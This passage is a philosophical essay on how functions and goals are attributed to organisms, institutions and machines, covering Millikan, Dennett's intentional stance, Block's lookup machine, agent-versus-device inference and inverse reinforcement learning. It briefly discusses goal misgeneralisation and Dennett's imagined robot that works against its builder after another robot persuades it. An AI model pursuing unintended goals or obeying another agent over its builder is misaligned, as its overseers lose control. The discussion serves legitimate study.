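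The selected-effect account seems least natural for new traits, because it implies that they have no function when they first appear. In 1848, a collector in Manchester caught a dark specimen of the peppered moth, which is usually pale. Soot had blackened the city's trees, and birds found pale moths more easily. By 1895, about 98 per cent of the local moths were dark. On this account, hiding the moth was not yet the function of the first dark moth's wings, even though they seem to have helped hide it. Dark wings acquired that function gradually, as birds ate the pale moths. Biologists who adopt the account have to accept this, but they can still call the first dark moth's colour useful.

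According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed versions of the theory in which only recent selection gives a trait its function, partly to avoid saying that a penguin's flippers are for flying. On these versions, the moths' dark wings have lost their function. The wings once hid the moths, but as Britain cleaned up its air in the second half of the twentieth century, they made the moths easier to see, and pale moths became common again.

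Swampman comes from a 1987 story by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp near Davidson, destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, which walks out of the swamp and behaves just as he would have. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but it isn't a copy of earlier hearts in Millikan's sense, because nothing about those hearts caused it to exist. Millikan accepts that it has no proper function. She discusses a similar case and compares the copy's heart to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even when they know perfectly well what "gold" means. She adds that nothing nearly so complex has ever appeared without the right kind of history.

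Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which Swampman was the main thing that put its author's colleagues off theories that base the content of thoughts on such functions. But much of the oddity disappears if functions and goals are different things. If Swampman goes out in the cold, he shivers and his temperature stays near 37°C, so he passes the disturbance test and has goals despite having no past. If his heart were failing, a doctor would treat it like anyone else's, because the rest of his body needs the blood. The example shows that people mean more by "purpose" than selected effects, but it does little to show that ordinary hearts have no selected effects.

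### Institutions and the need for a mechanism

Sociologists had been attributing functions to customs and institutions long before Wright. In 1949, Robert Merton distinguished the *manifest* functions of a practice, which participants intend and recognise, from its *latent* functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. In his best-known example, Hopi people hold ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies don't bring rain, but they strengthen the group's sense of identity by regularly gathering its scattered members for a common activity.

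Merton's distinction is useful for describing effects, but a beneficial effect that nobody noticed doesn't by itself explain why people keep up a practice. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster pressed this objection in the late 1970s and 1980s. He held that a latent function explains a practice only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The practice produces the effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
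3. The people who carry on the practice don't intend the effect.
4. The group doesn't recognise the effect, or doesn't recognise that the practice causes it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going, through a chain of causes that runs through the group.

Elster complained that social scientists often established the first few conditions and took the last for granted. For the Hopi ceremonies, one would need evidence that communities that stopped holding them drifted apart, and that those that continued stayed together and therefore went on holding them. One of the few examples Elster thought had the right form came from economics. Managers may follow crude rules of thumb without trying to maximise profit, but firms with unprofitable rules go bankrupt, so the surviving firms behave roughly as if they were maximising profit.

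The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that one can have good evidence for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin, for example, could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly. Cohen is right, but the naturalists had seen the same fit between structure and use in thousands of species, while a sociologist often has a single case and many effects to choose from. Elster's demand is therefore fair for most claims about an institution's hidden purpose.

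Practices and institutions can be selected for their effects without competition between rival groups. *"Why" Functions* (1987) argues that an effect can help explain a practice if someone selects the practice from several options because of that effect. Garson suggests that some social institutions may outlast others because of what they do, and so acquire functions without being copied.

### "The purpose of a system is what it rewards"

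Organisations also select among the things their staff do, by paying for some of them. In 2025, an essayist drew on experience as an employee to propose that a system's purpose is what it rewards, an amendment to Beer's dictum that Reddy had come close to making. Meta says it exists to connect people, but according to this former employee, it judged staff by how much time they got users to spend looking at screens and clicking on advertisements. At Google Search, the company mainly rewarded people for making search useful. The proposal handles some harmful side effects well. No police department rewards its officers for shooting innocent people, so by this test such shootings aren't its purpose, however often they happen.

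Readers objected that managers can reward the wrong thing by mistake, because what they can measure is only a rough guide to what they want. They also objected that a reward can serve a more distant aim. For example, a political party may reward its staff for raising money because it needs money to win power and power to change the law. The essayist replied that this is fine if the party also rewards the higher aim, or at least checks that fundraising isn't damaging it. Another reader objected that nobody rewards a car, although a car plainly has a purpose.

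One commenter suggested a better rule, that a system's purpose is whatever it does that contributes to its own continued existence. Carrying passengers helps keep a city's buses running, but emitting carbon dioxide doesn't. The rule is close to the organisational account and has the weakness Elster identified, which is that it is easy to invent a story about how some bad effect helps an organisation survive.

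The two rules can disagree because rewards and survival select different things. Staff keep up the practices that earn them bonuses, but the company still exists because of its customers, investors and regulators. If Meta rewards staff for increasing the time people spend on its sites, that is good evidence of what their projects are for. It is weaker evidence of what Meta as a whole is for, unless the extra time also brings in the money that keeps the company going. It probably does for Meta, but a hospital could reward doctors for billing insurers and still owe its survival to its reputation for curing people.

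### Training as a kind of selection

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely to recur. On a selected-effect account, a system could therefore acquire functions of its own during training, and these may differ from both what its developer intended and what it now does.

Whether training counts as selection depends on how strictly one defines the word. Developers usually have a program repeatedly adjust the settings of a single controller, rather than breeding thousands of controllers and copying the best ones. Definitions that require copying, as Millikan's and Neander's do for organs, don't obviously cover this. Garson's definition is broader, because it counts any activity that caused a trait to reproduce or persist better than others in a population. Reinforcement learning closely resembles his example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more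 reliably than a softer one. The piercing cry persists better than the softer one and so acquires the function of attracting the father.

A broad definition of function may include effects that are not functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the competing things belong to a population. A simpler difference is that reward makes an action occur more often than it did before, whereas hardness only makes a rock last longer than its neighbours.

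Suppose a developer wants a room at 20°C but trains a heating controller with a faulty sensor, so the controller keeps the room at 25°C. A year later, a memory fault changes one of the controller's settings, and it begins to hold the room at 17°C. The developer's intent is still 20°C, the selected effect is 25°C, and the controller's present behaviour is directed at 17°C. Someone who looks only at the present can't say that anything has gone wrong with the controller. Someone who knows its history can say that it is malfunctioning, though repairing it would only return the room to 25°C, which the developer never wanted.

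Millikan's full definition complicates the case, because it also gives a thing a "derived" function if it is the product of something whose own function is to bring about a result by making such things. She includes people's intentions among the things that have functions, so the developer's intention would give the controller a derived function of keeping the room at 20°C, in addition to whatever function it gained in training. One must therefore ask which process selected a trained system as well as what it was selected for.

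A selected effect isn't the same as the reward function either. The developer might have included a large penalty for letting the room exceed 40°C, but if the room never came near 40°C during training, the penalty didn't affect which behaviour training selected. The trained system may also end up with a goal that differs from the selected effect. When a system competently pursues a different goal in new conditions, AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

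### The frog and the fly

A trait's history of selection also leaves some doubt about what the trait was selected for. A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small pellet thrown past it. Experimenters at MIT reported in 1959 that a frog would starve surrounded by dead flies, because it reacts to small things only when they move. One can describe the snap as being for catching flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these were nearly always the same objects. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed if the snap is for catching food, but has succeeded if it is for catching small, dark, moving things.

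The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't determine which of these descriptions is correct, because the same frogs would have survived under each. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem and holds that nobody has yet solved it satisfactorily.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished between the things that are selected and the property they are selected for. He described a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, so that only the smallest balls reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because a small red ball would have got through and a large green one wouldn't. Even when two properties always occur together, selection may depend on only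 one of them.

A fly without nutrients would have done the frog's ancestors no good, so being a fly didn't matter in itself. It mattered that the prey was small, dark and moving, which made the frog snap, and that it was nutritious, which kept the frog alive. Millikan emphasises what the frog's body needs, and Neander emphasises what its visual system responds to. Each gives a reasonable answer to a slightly different question, and nothing else in the frog's selection history shows that only one of them states its real purpose.

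Developers can often do better, because they know how they calculated the reward and can rerun the training with one thing changed. In the controller's training, the room was at 25°C whenever the faulty sensor read 20. If a draught had cooled the sensor but not the room, the reward would have depended on the sensor's reading. The training therefore selected for a reading of 20, and the warm room was a by-product.

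Even so, the developer can know what training selected for without knowing what kind of controller it produced. Suppose the windows stayed shut throughout training, and the room lost 100 watts for every degree it was warmer than the outdoors. One possible controller corrects any change in the faulty sensor's reading. Another uses only an outdoor thermometer and supplies 100 watts for each degree the outdoor temperature is below 25°C. Both keep the room at 25°C and earn the same reward, so training could have selected either one for the same effect.

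If someone opens a window on a 10°C day and the heat loss rises to 150 watts per degree, the first controller increases the heating to 2,250 watts and the room stays at 25°C. The second still supplies 1,500 watts, so the room cools to 20°C, which is the temperature the developer wanted, but the second controller does nothing to keep it there.

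## Goals as the best prediction of what a system will do

Someone living with either of the two heating controllers mostly needs to know what it will do next. If they assume that it wants the room at 25°C, they can correctly predict what the controller with the indoor sensor will do when a window opens, but not what the one with the outdoor thermometer will do. In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of success the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. On his view, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with that goal.

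### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. Predicting a chess computer's next move from the *physical stance* means working out the state of its circuits and applying the laws of physics. This should always work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation before the game ended.

Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the circuits and assumes that the computer will do what it was designed to do. A programmer could predict its move by following the program step by step. Most people take this stance towards an alarm clock. They expect it to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when a system is broken or when conditions such as extreme cold stop it from working as designed.

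Taking the *intentional stance* toward a chess computer means treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if the beliefs are true. A human opponent assumes that the computer knows the position and wants to win. If the computer would eventually lose a rook by taking her knight, she expects it to leave the knight alone. She may not be able to predict the exact move, but she can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

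The stances can disagree about the thermostat with the faulty sensor. Someone who reads the dial and assumes the device works as designed will expect the room to reach 20°C. An engineer who examines the sensor will predict 25°C, and so will someone who has watched the thermostat for a week and treats it as wanting 25°C. Dennett's rules begin with what a system ought to want given its purpose, so the designer's intent may supply the first guess. But the test is whether the predictions come true, and here a goal of 25°C predicts the room's temperature better than a goal of 20°C.

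Dennett calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from this stance an *intentional system*. He holds that having beliefs and desires is just being such a system.

### The lectern and the thermostat

This definition seems to apply to everything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in the room where he is lecturing. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does.

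He answers that nobody learned anything from the prediction, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and he chose its beliefs and desires to match. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance often lets us make predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

Attributing a goal to the lectern also predicts its behaviour badly once someone disturbs it. If it wanted to stay at the centre of the room, it should resist a push or come back afterwards, but it does neither. We could say that it now wants to be in the corridor, but that again fits the desire to the result. Abel and colleagues' example of a rock that supposedly wants to convince all observers that it is a rock has the same defect.

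Other cases are less clear. An electrician once gave Dennett useful advice about protecting a water pump by telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett admits that the strategy works a little even here, and he declines to draw a line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that we merely find it useful to treat as if they did.

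The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He says talk of goals is justified when it unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no one chemical process accounts for just those cases. An ordinary thermostat would not qualify, since one switch explains everything it does. The rule is a good guide to when we can't do without goals, but a less good guide to when goals help us predict behaviour. A householder who doesn't know how a thermostat works can still predict what the heater will do from what the thermostat "wants".

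Dennett treats the difference between thermostats and people as a matter of degree. A thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so very little about it concerns heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do, until it is hard to imagine it working as anything but a heating controller, though there is no particular moment when it begins to have real beliefs about heat.

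### Whether goals are merely useful

People who can't follow a computer's circuits find it convenient to talk about what the computer wants, but that may only reflect the limits of their understanding. Dennett discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything humans do from physics alone. They would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats, and would never need to suppose that we wanted anything.

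Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians could predict every movement of his fingers. But they might not notice that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including a narrowly avoided collision at a junction five miles away. The human's success with so little information would look like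 magic to the Martian.

A decade later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a more exact account of what the Martians miss. He prints a grid of 900 dots that form five black bars, and adds varying numbers of random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each choice between black and white. Stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions can take fewer. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, there are nine exceptions, and locating each takes about ten bits, so the list needs about 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description. A goal can be a real pattern in a system's behaviour in this sense, because one short description replaces a long list of movements, though with some errors.

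Observers can reasonably differ about how many errors to tolerate. Someone can make money betting on the next dot with either a simple rule that makes many errors or a complicated rule that makes few.

Dennett takes his other example from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of cells, each either on or off, and a single rule. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on will be on at the next step, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who can see the whole grid can predict its future perfectly by applying the rule.

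Yet one can in principle arrange the cells to form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a pattern that contained such a computer and could copy itself would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer could predict the computer's next chess move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move.

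This is a strong reply to the objection that goals are only a stopgap for people who don't know the full physics. In the Game of Life everyone knows the full physics, and there is still a pattern of chess playing to find. The reply doesn't establish that every system has one correct description, and Dennett doesn't claim that it does. He calls his position a mild realism. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought beliefs were real only if the pattern also appeared in the structures of the brain. Dennett regards that as a separate hypothesis, which could be false without making the predictions any worse.

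### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses an American drinks machine to ask what makes a response a mistake. The machine contains a coin-testing device that accepts quarters, which he calls a "two-bitser" after the American slang for a quarter. The device also accepts certain worthless metal discs, known as slugs, and sometimes rejects a good quarter. The machine's owners would call both responses errors.

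Someone then ships the device to Panama. Vending machines can't distinguish the quarter-balboas minted for Panama between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device accepts quarter-balboas, which is the right response in Panama, where an American quarter counts as a slug. The move changes what counts as success without changing anything inside the device.

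According to Dennett, the device's function after the move depends on why it is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is its function from the first coin it accepts. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a coin means nothing, though someone may soon notice that it is useful and start using it.

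Dennett follows Millikan's account of function here but draws a more radical conclusion. He thinks evolution designed human minds much as engineers design devices. When two interpretations of a coin tester are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them right, and he says the same of our thoughts.

In this example, the operator's intent determines which of the device's responses are errors, but it doesn't affect the responses themselves, because the device would accept either coin in either country. To predict what the device will do with the next coin, we need to know the coin's size, weight and material, but not who owns the machine. Moving the device therefore changes its function but not its goal, if it has one.

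Intent is more useful for predicting what will happen over several years. Dennett expects that if slugs became common, the owners would install a more discriminating tester. American owners who kept finding quarter-balboas in their machines would want a tester that rejected those coins, while Panamanian owners would want one that rejected quarters. If we count the owners as part of the system, it adapts in opposite ways in the two countries, as their intent predicts.

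A builder's intent predicts a machine's behavior less well when the machine does more of its own planning. In the same essay, Dennett imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping capsule. For four centuries the robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and perhaps form alliances with other robots, so its builder has to let it work out its own subsidiary goals. It might then act against the builder's purposes, for example because another robot had persuaded it to put some other project first. In that case, predictions based on the builder's wishes would be wrong.

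### A machine with a reply to everything

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that behaves intelligently although nothing in it thinks. Programmers first list every typed conversation lasting an hour or less in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. To give the replies a consistent character, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

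A judge types a sentence, and the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for an hour whatever the judge says. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

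Block's main target was the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies, but his example is also a problem for Dennett. Someone could predict the machine rather well by treating it as an elderly aunt who wanted a pleasant chat. If the machine has no beliefs or desires, being predictable in this way isn't enough for having them.

A defender of Dennett can reply that no such machine could exist. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to provide for 10⁹⁰ sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett makes a related point about brains in *True Believers*. A small increase in what a system has to cope with can multiply the complexity of its machinery, so a compact system that behaves so flexibly must be using some efficient way of representing the world.

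Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That answer is fair, but the objection about size still gives an observer of real machines good reason to doubt that a complete list of conversations explains what they do.

In another of Block's examples, one that could actually happen, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. His play looks brilliant, but he got the method from a comic book. A disturbance would expose him. If one grandmaster deliberately blundered, Jones would repeat the blunder in the other game, and if one went home, he would have no moves to copy. The conversation machine doesn't have this weakness during its hour, but it can't respond after the hour ends.

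Block says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because they processed information differently than we do. His argument succeeds against the claim that intelligence consists in behaviour. It is weaker against the claim that a system has a goal, at least in the thin sense in which a torpedo has one, since nobody supposed that a torpedo was intelligent. The argument also gives observers a reason to care about a system's inner workings, because these determine when the system will stop behaving as it has so far. Observers may be unable to foresee that change from a record of successful predictions.

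### Where the system ends

To predict a system, an observer has to decide where it begins and ends. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that this decision can determine whether there is a goal. Samengo starts from what Braithwaite called plasticity, in which different starting points lead to the same end. A football, for example, may start anywhere in the stadium and still end up in the net. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in, and Samengo equates pursuing a goal with a fall in entropy.

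Her main example is a demon that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined. Gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. The demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and closes it to molecules coming from the left, until all the gas is in the left chamber. If the observer counts only the gas as the system, its entropy falls and the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. If the observer includes the demon, whose memory now records where the molecules were, the total entropy stays the same and the goal disappears.

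Falling entropy is too loose a test for having a goal. A cup of coffee loses entropy as it cools, whatever temperature it starts at, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to reach room temperature. The demon is still a problem for Dennett, because "the gas wants to be on the left" predicts the gas's behavior well.

Samengo gives part of the answer. If the demon took weekends off, an observer who attributed the goal to the gas would make wrong predictions every weekend, and would do better by taking the demon's schedule into account. The observer is free to choose the boundary, but some boundaries lead to better predictions than others. The best boundary also depends on what the observer wants to predict. The coin tester alone is enough to predict what happens to the next coin, but predicting what will replace the tester requires including its owners.

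### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They assume the system's boundary is already settled and leave out the design stance, which leaves two hypotheses. The system is either a *device*, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or an *agent*, which chooses the actions that would best achieve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes.

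The observer begins by giving the two hypotheses equal probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Here P(behaviour | agent) is the probability that an agent would have acted as the system did, given the inputs it received. Since the observer doesn't know which goal an agent would have, this is an average over the possible goals *g*:

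P(behaviour | agent) = Σ *w*(*g*) × P(behaviour | goal *g*),

where *w*(*g*) is the weight that the observer gives to each goal beforehand, and the weights add up to 1. P(behaviour | device) is a similar average over possible rules.

Suppose a cleaning robot moves to the right along a corridor until it meets a wall, then up a side passage to its charger. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that neither agents nor devices make mistakes. The observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be heading for any of four places, and only the charger lies this way, so an agent would make this journey with probability 1/4.

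A device's rule specifies a direction for each combination of what is ahead and which way the robot is facing. The journey involves three such situations: clear floor while facing right, a wall while facing right, and clear floor while facing up. The robot could have gone in any of four directions in each, so the probability that a randomly chosen rule would produce the journey is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. The result is

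P(agent | behaviour) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/64) = 16/17, or about 94%.

If the observer releases the robot elsewhere and it reaches the charger again after meeting two new situations, the device's figure falls to 1/1,024. The agent's figure is still 1/4, because the goal that explained the first journey also explains the second. The probability that the robot is an agent rises to 256/257, or 99.6%. This illustrates Dennett's point about short descriptions, since one goal covers situations that the observer hasn't seen yet, while the rule needs a separate entry for each.

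The researchers tried the method on a triangle that moved around a simple maze containing four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. A device could have any of about 280 trillion rules, each covering 24 situations. The researchers chose the triangle's path themselves, and the calculation gave these odds:

| What the triangle did | Favoured hypothesis | Odds |
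|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another | Agent, if agents can change their goals | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classed it as a device. The researchers say that a simple reaction explains the turning at walls better than a desire to avoid them. But this experiment didn't fairly test the agent hypothesis, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals.

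Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device can depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. For the triangle that changed direction, the odds overwhelmingly favour an agent if agents can switch goals, but favour a device by about a trillion to one if they can't. The favoured hypothesis can also predict poorly. For the random path, giving each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would have made the observed moves about 20 times more probable than the device hypothesis did. *Agents and Devices* accepts that the probability of a system being an agent is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

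The paper also describes a general version in which a device can be any computer program, with more weight on shorter programs. But a program can itself contain a planner and a goal, so any agent is also a device. Its description as a device is longer than its description as an agent by only a fixed amount, however long the observer watches. The researchers suggest penalising programs for running time as well as length. Agents then need a penalty too, because their planning isn't counted against them, and without one everything might look like an agent.

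Because the method relies only on behaviour, a system that merely reacts can count as an agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. Block's conversation machine could count as an agent for the same reason, if the observer's list of goals included holding a sensible conversation.

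Later researchers have approached the problem in other ways. Simon McGregor returned to it in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, and others have measured goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on theirs, where "functional" means that the definition does not concern whether a system has experiences.

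An observer could apply such a definition to the cleaning robot by moving the charger, as the lamp is moved in the 1943 example, and checking whether the robot takes a new route when it has information about the move.

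## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

An observer can describe a thermostat with a faulty sensor as aiming at 25°C, or as aiming at 20°C and misreading the temperature. Both descriptions predict the same room temperature, even when someone opens a window. The observer can infer a system's goal from its behaviour only by also assuming something about what the system believes and how well it chooses. Economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, when they tried to infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases.

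### Revealed preference

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by their choices alone, without guessing how much pleasure they got. If a woman takes blueberries when she could have had huckleberries for the same money, she has *revealed* a preference for blueberries. Samuelson's main condition was that choices be consistent, so someone who picks A when B is available should not pick B on another day when A is available. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that if a shopper's choices meet a stronger condition, which also forbids longer cycles, the shopper can be treated as maximising a *utility function*, a rule that gives higher numbers to whatever the shopper prefers.

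Consistent choices can still be mistaken. Suppose a shop has swapped the labels on its blueberry and huckleberry jam, and a man who wants to give his mother blueberry jam buys her the jar marked "blueberry" every Christmas. If we looked only at his choices, we would conclude that he prefers to give her huckleberry. To find out what he wants, we have to know that he believes the label. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists rely on this kind of knowledge even when they claim to define preferences by choices. He says that in their actual work, preferences are states of mind that determine choices only together with beliefs.

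In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference an often acceptable approximation, but point out that people who fail to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does has the same fault, because it counts a system's failures as part of its purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe software that shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from the sales that people really like the products.

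Even if people never make mistakes, their choices can fit more than one set of preferences. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine a perfectly rational person who always picks cake over a painful death. She might care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, and might most prefer a painful death imposed on her without a choice. She would still take the cake whenever she was offered the choice. Asking which of the two she would like to have imposed doesn't help, because that is also a choice. No record of choices can rule out such preferences, though nobody believes anyone has them.

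### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, works backwards from a policy to a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell suggested using it to teach machines skills from expert demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

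They assumed that the system chooses perfectly, and worked out every reward function under which its policy would be the best one. Write *V*(*s*) for the total reward the system can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the state. For every state *s* and every other action *a* that the system could take there,

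Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, chosen action) × *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′),

where P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. In words, the chosen action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

A reward function that is zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. It makes every *V* zero, so the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0 and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked, among rewards of limited size, for one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, because under it no policy beats any other. The rule is a sensible way to get a useful answer, but the observer supplies it, and nothing in a system's behaviour shows that its goal is the one with the widest margin.

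### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay where it is. Wherever it starts, it goes to cell 5, which has a lamp and a charger, and stays there.

Suppose the robot chooses perfectly, earns a reward at each step for the cell it is in, and counts each reward 10 per cent less for every step it has to wait. The condition above then reduces to

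*V*(1) ≤ *V*(2) ≤ *V*(3) ≤ *V*(4) ≤ *V*(5).

Many rewards satisfy it.

| Possible goal | Reward per step in cells 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Be in cell 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Get out of the first four cells | −1, −1, −1, −1, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Be in cell 5, with a weaker liking for cell 2 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 1 |
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Some of this variety is harmless. "Be in cell 5" and "get out of the first four cells" rank everything the robot could do in the same order, because they differ only in that every number in one is 1 lower than in the other. They are the same goal written in two ways, just as 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature.

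The liking for cell 2 is a real difference, and the robot's behaviour only narrows down how strong it is. If cell 5 is worth 1 per step and cells 1, 3 and 4 are worth nothing, then cell 2 can be worth anything from −7.29 to 0.81. Above that range, the robot would stop in cell 2 once it got there. Below it, a robot in cell 1 would stay put rather than cross cell 2. Within the range, the robot walks to cell 5 exactly as before, so an observer can't tell whether it likes or dislikes cell 2.

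None of these rewards distinguishes the lamp from the charger, since both are in cell 5. The observer has to move something to tell them apart. The table shows which cell the robot would end up in if each change were made on its own.

| What the robot is after | Lamp moved to cell 1 | Charger moved to cell 1 | Sixth cell added on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The charger | 5 | 1 | 5 |
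| Cell 5 itself | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The far right | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Each goal predicts a different row, so three experiments are enough to choose between them. AI researchers found the same kind of ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

Suppose the robot follows the lamp to cell 1 and stays in cell 5 in the other two experiments. It behaves like a robot that wants the lamp, but also like one that wants to recharge and believes chargers are wherever lamps are. To tell these apart, the observer can let the battery run low while the lamp is in cell 1 and the charger is in cell 5. If the robot finds no power under the lamp, looks elsewhere and afterwards ignores lamps, it was after the charger. If it sits under the lamp until the battery dies, it may want the light, or it may want power and be unable to revise its belief.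 If the belief is fixed, the observer cannot distinguish these two by rearranging the corridor.

### What more observation can settle

Further experiments therefore remove some ties between goals and leave others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which ties remain, under the generous assumptions that the observer has unlimited data and knows how the system turns rewards into actions.

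If the system always chooses perfectly, its policy fixes the reward only up to changes that leave the best actions in every state the same. The range for cell 2 is an example. Surprisingly, a system that makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that the mistakes are of the right kind. In a common model of noisy choice, which researchers call *Boltzmann rationality*, the system picks better actions more often, and

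P(action *a*) / P(action *b*) = exp(*β* × (value of *a* − value of *b*)),

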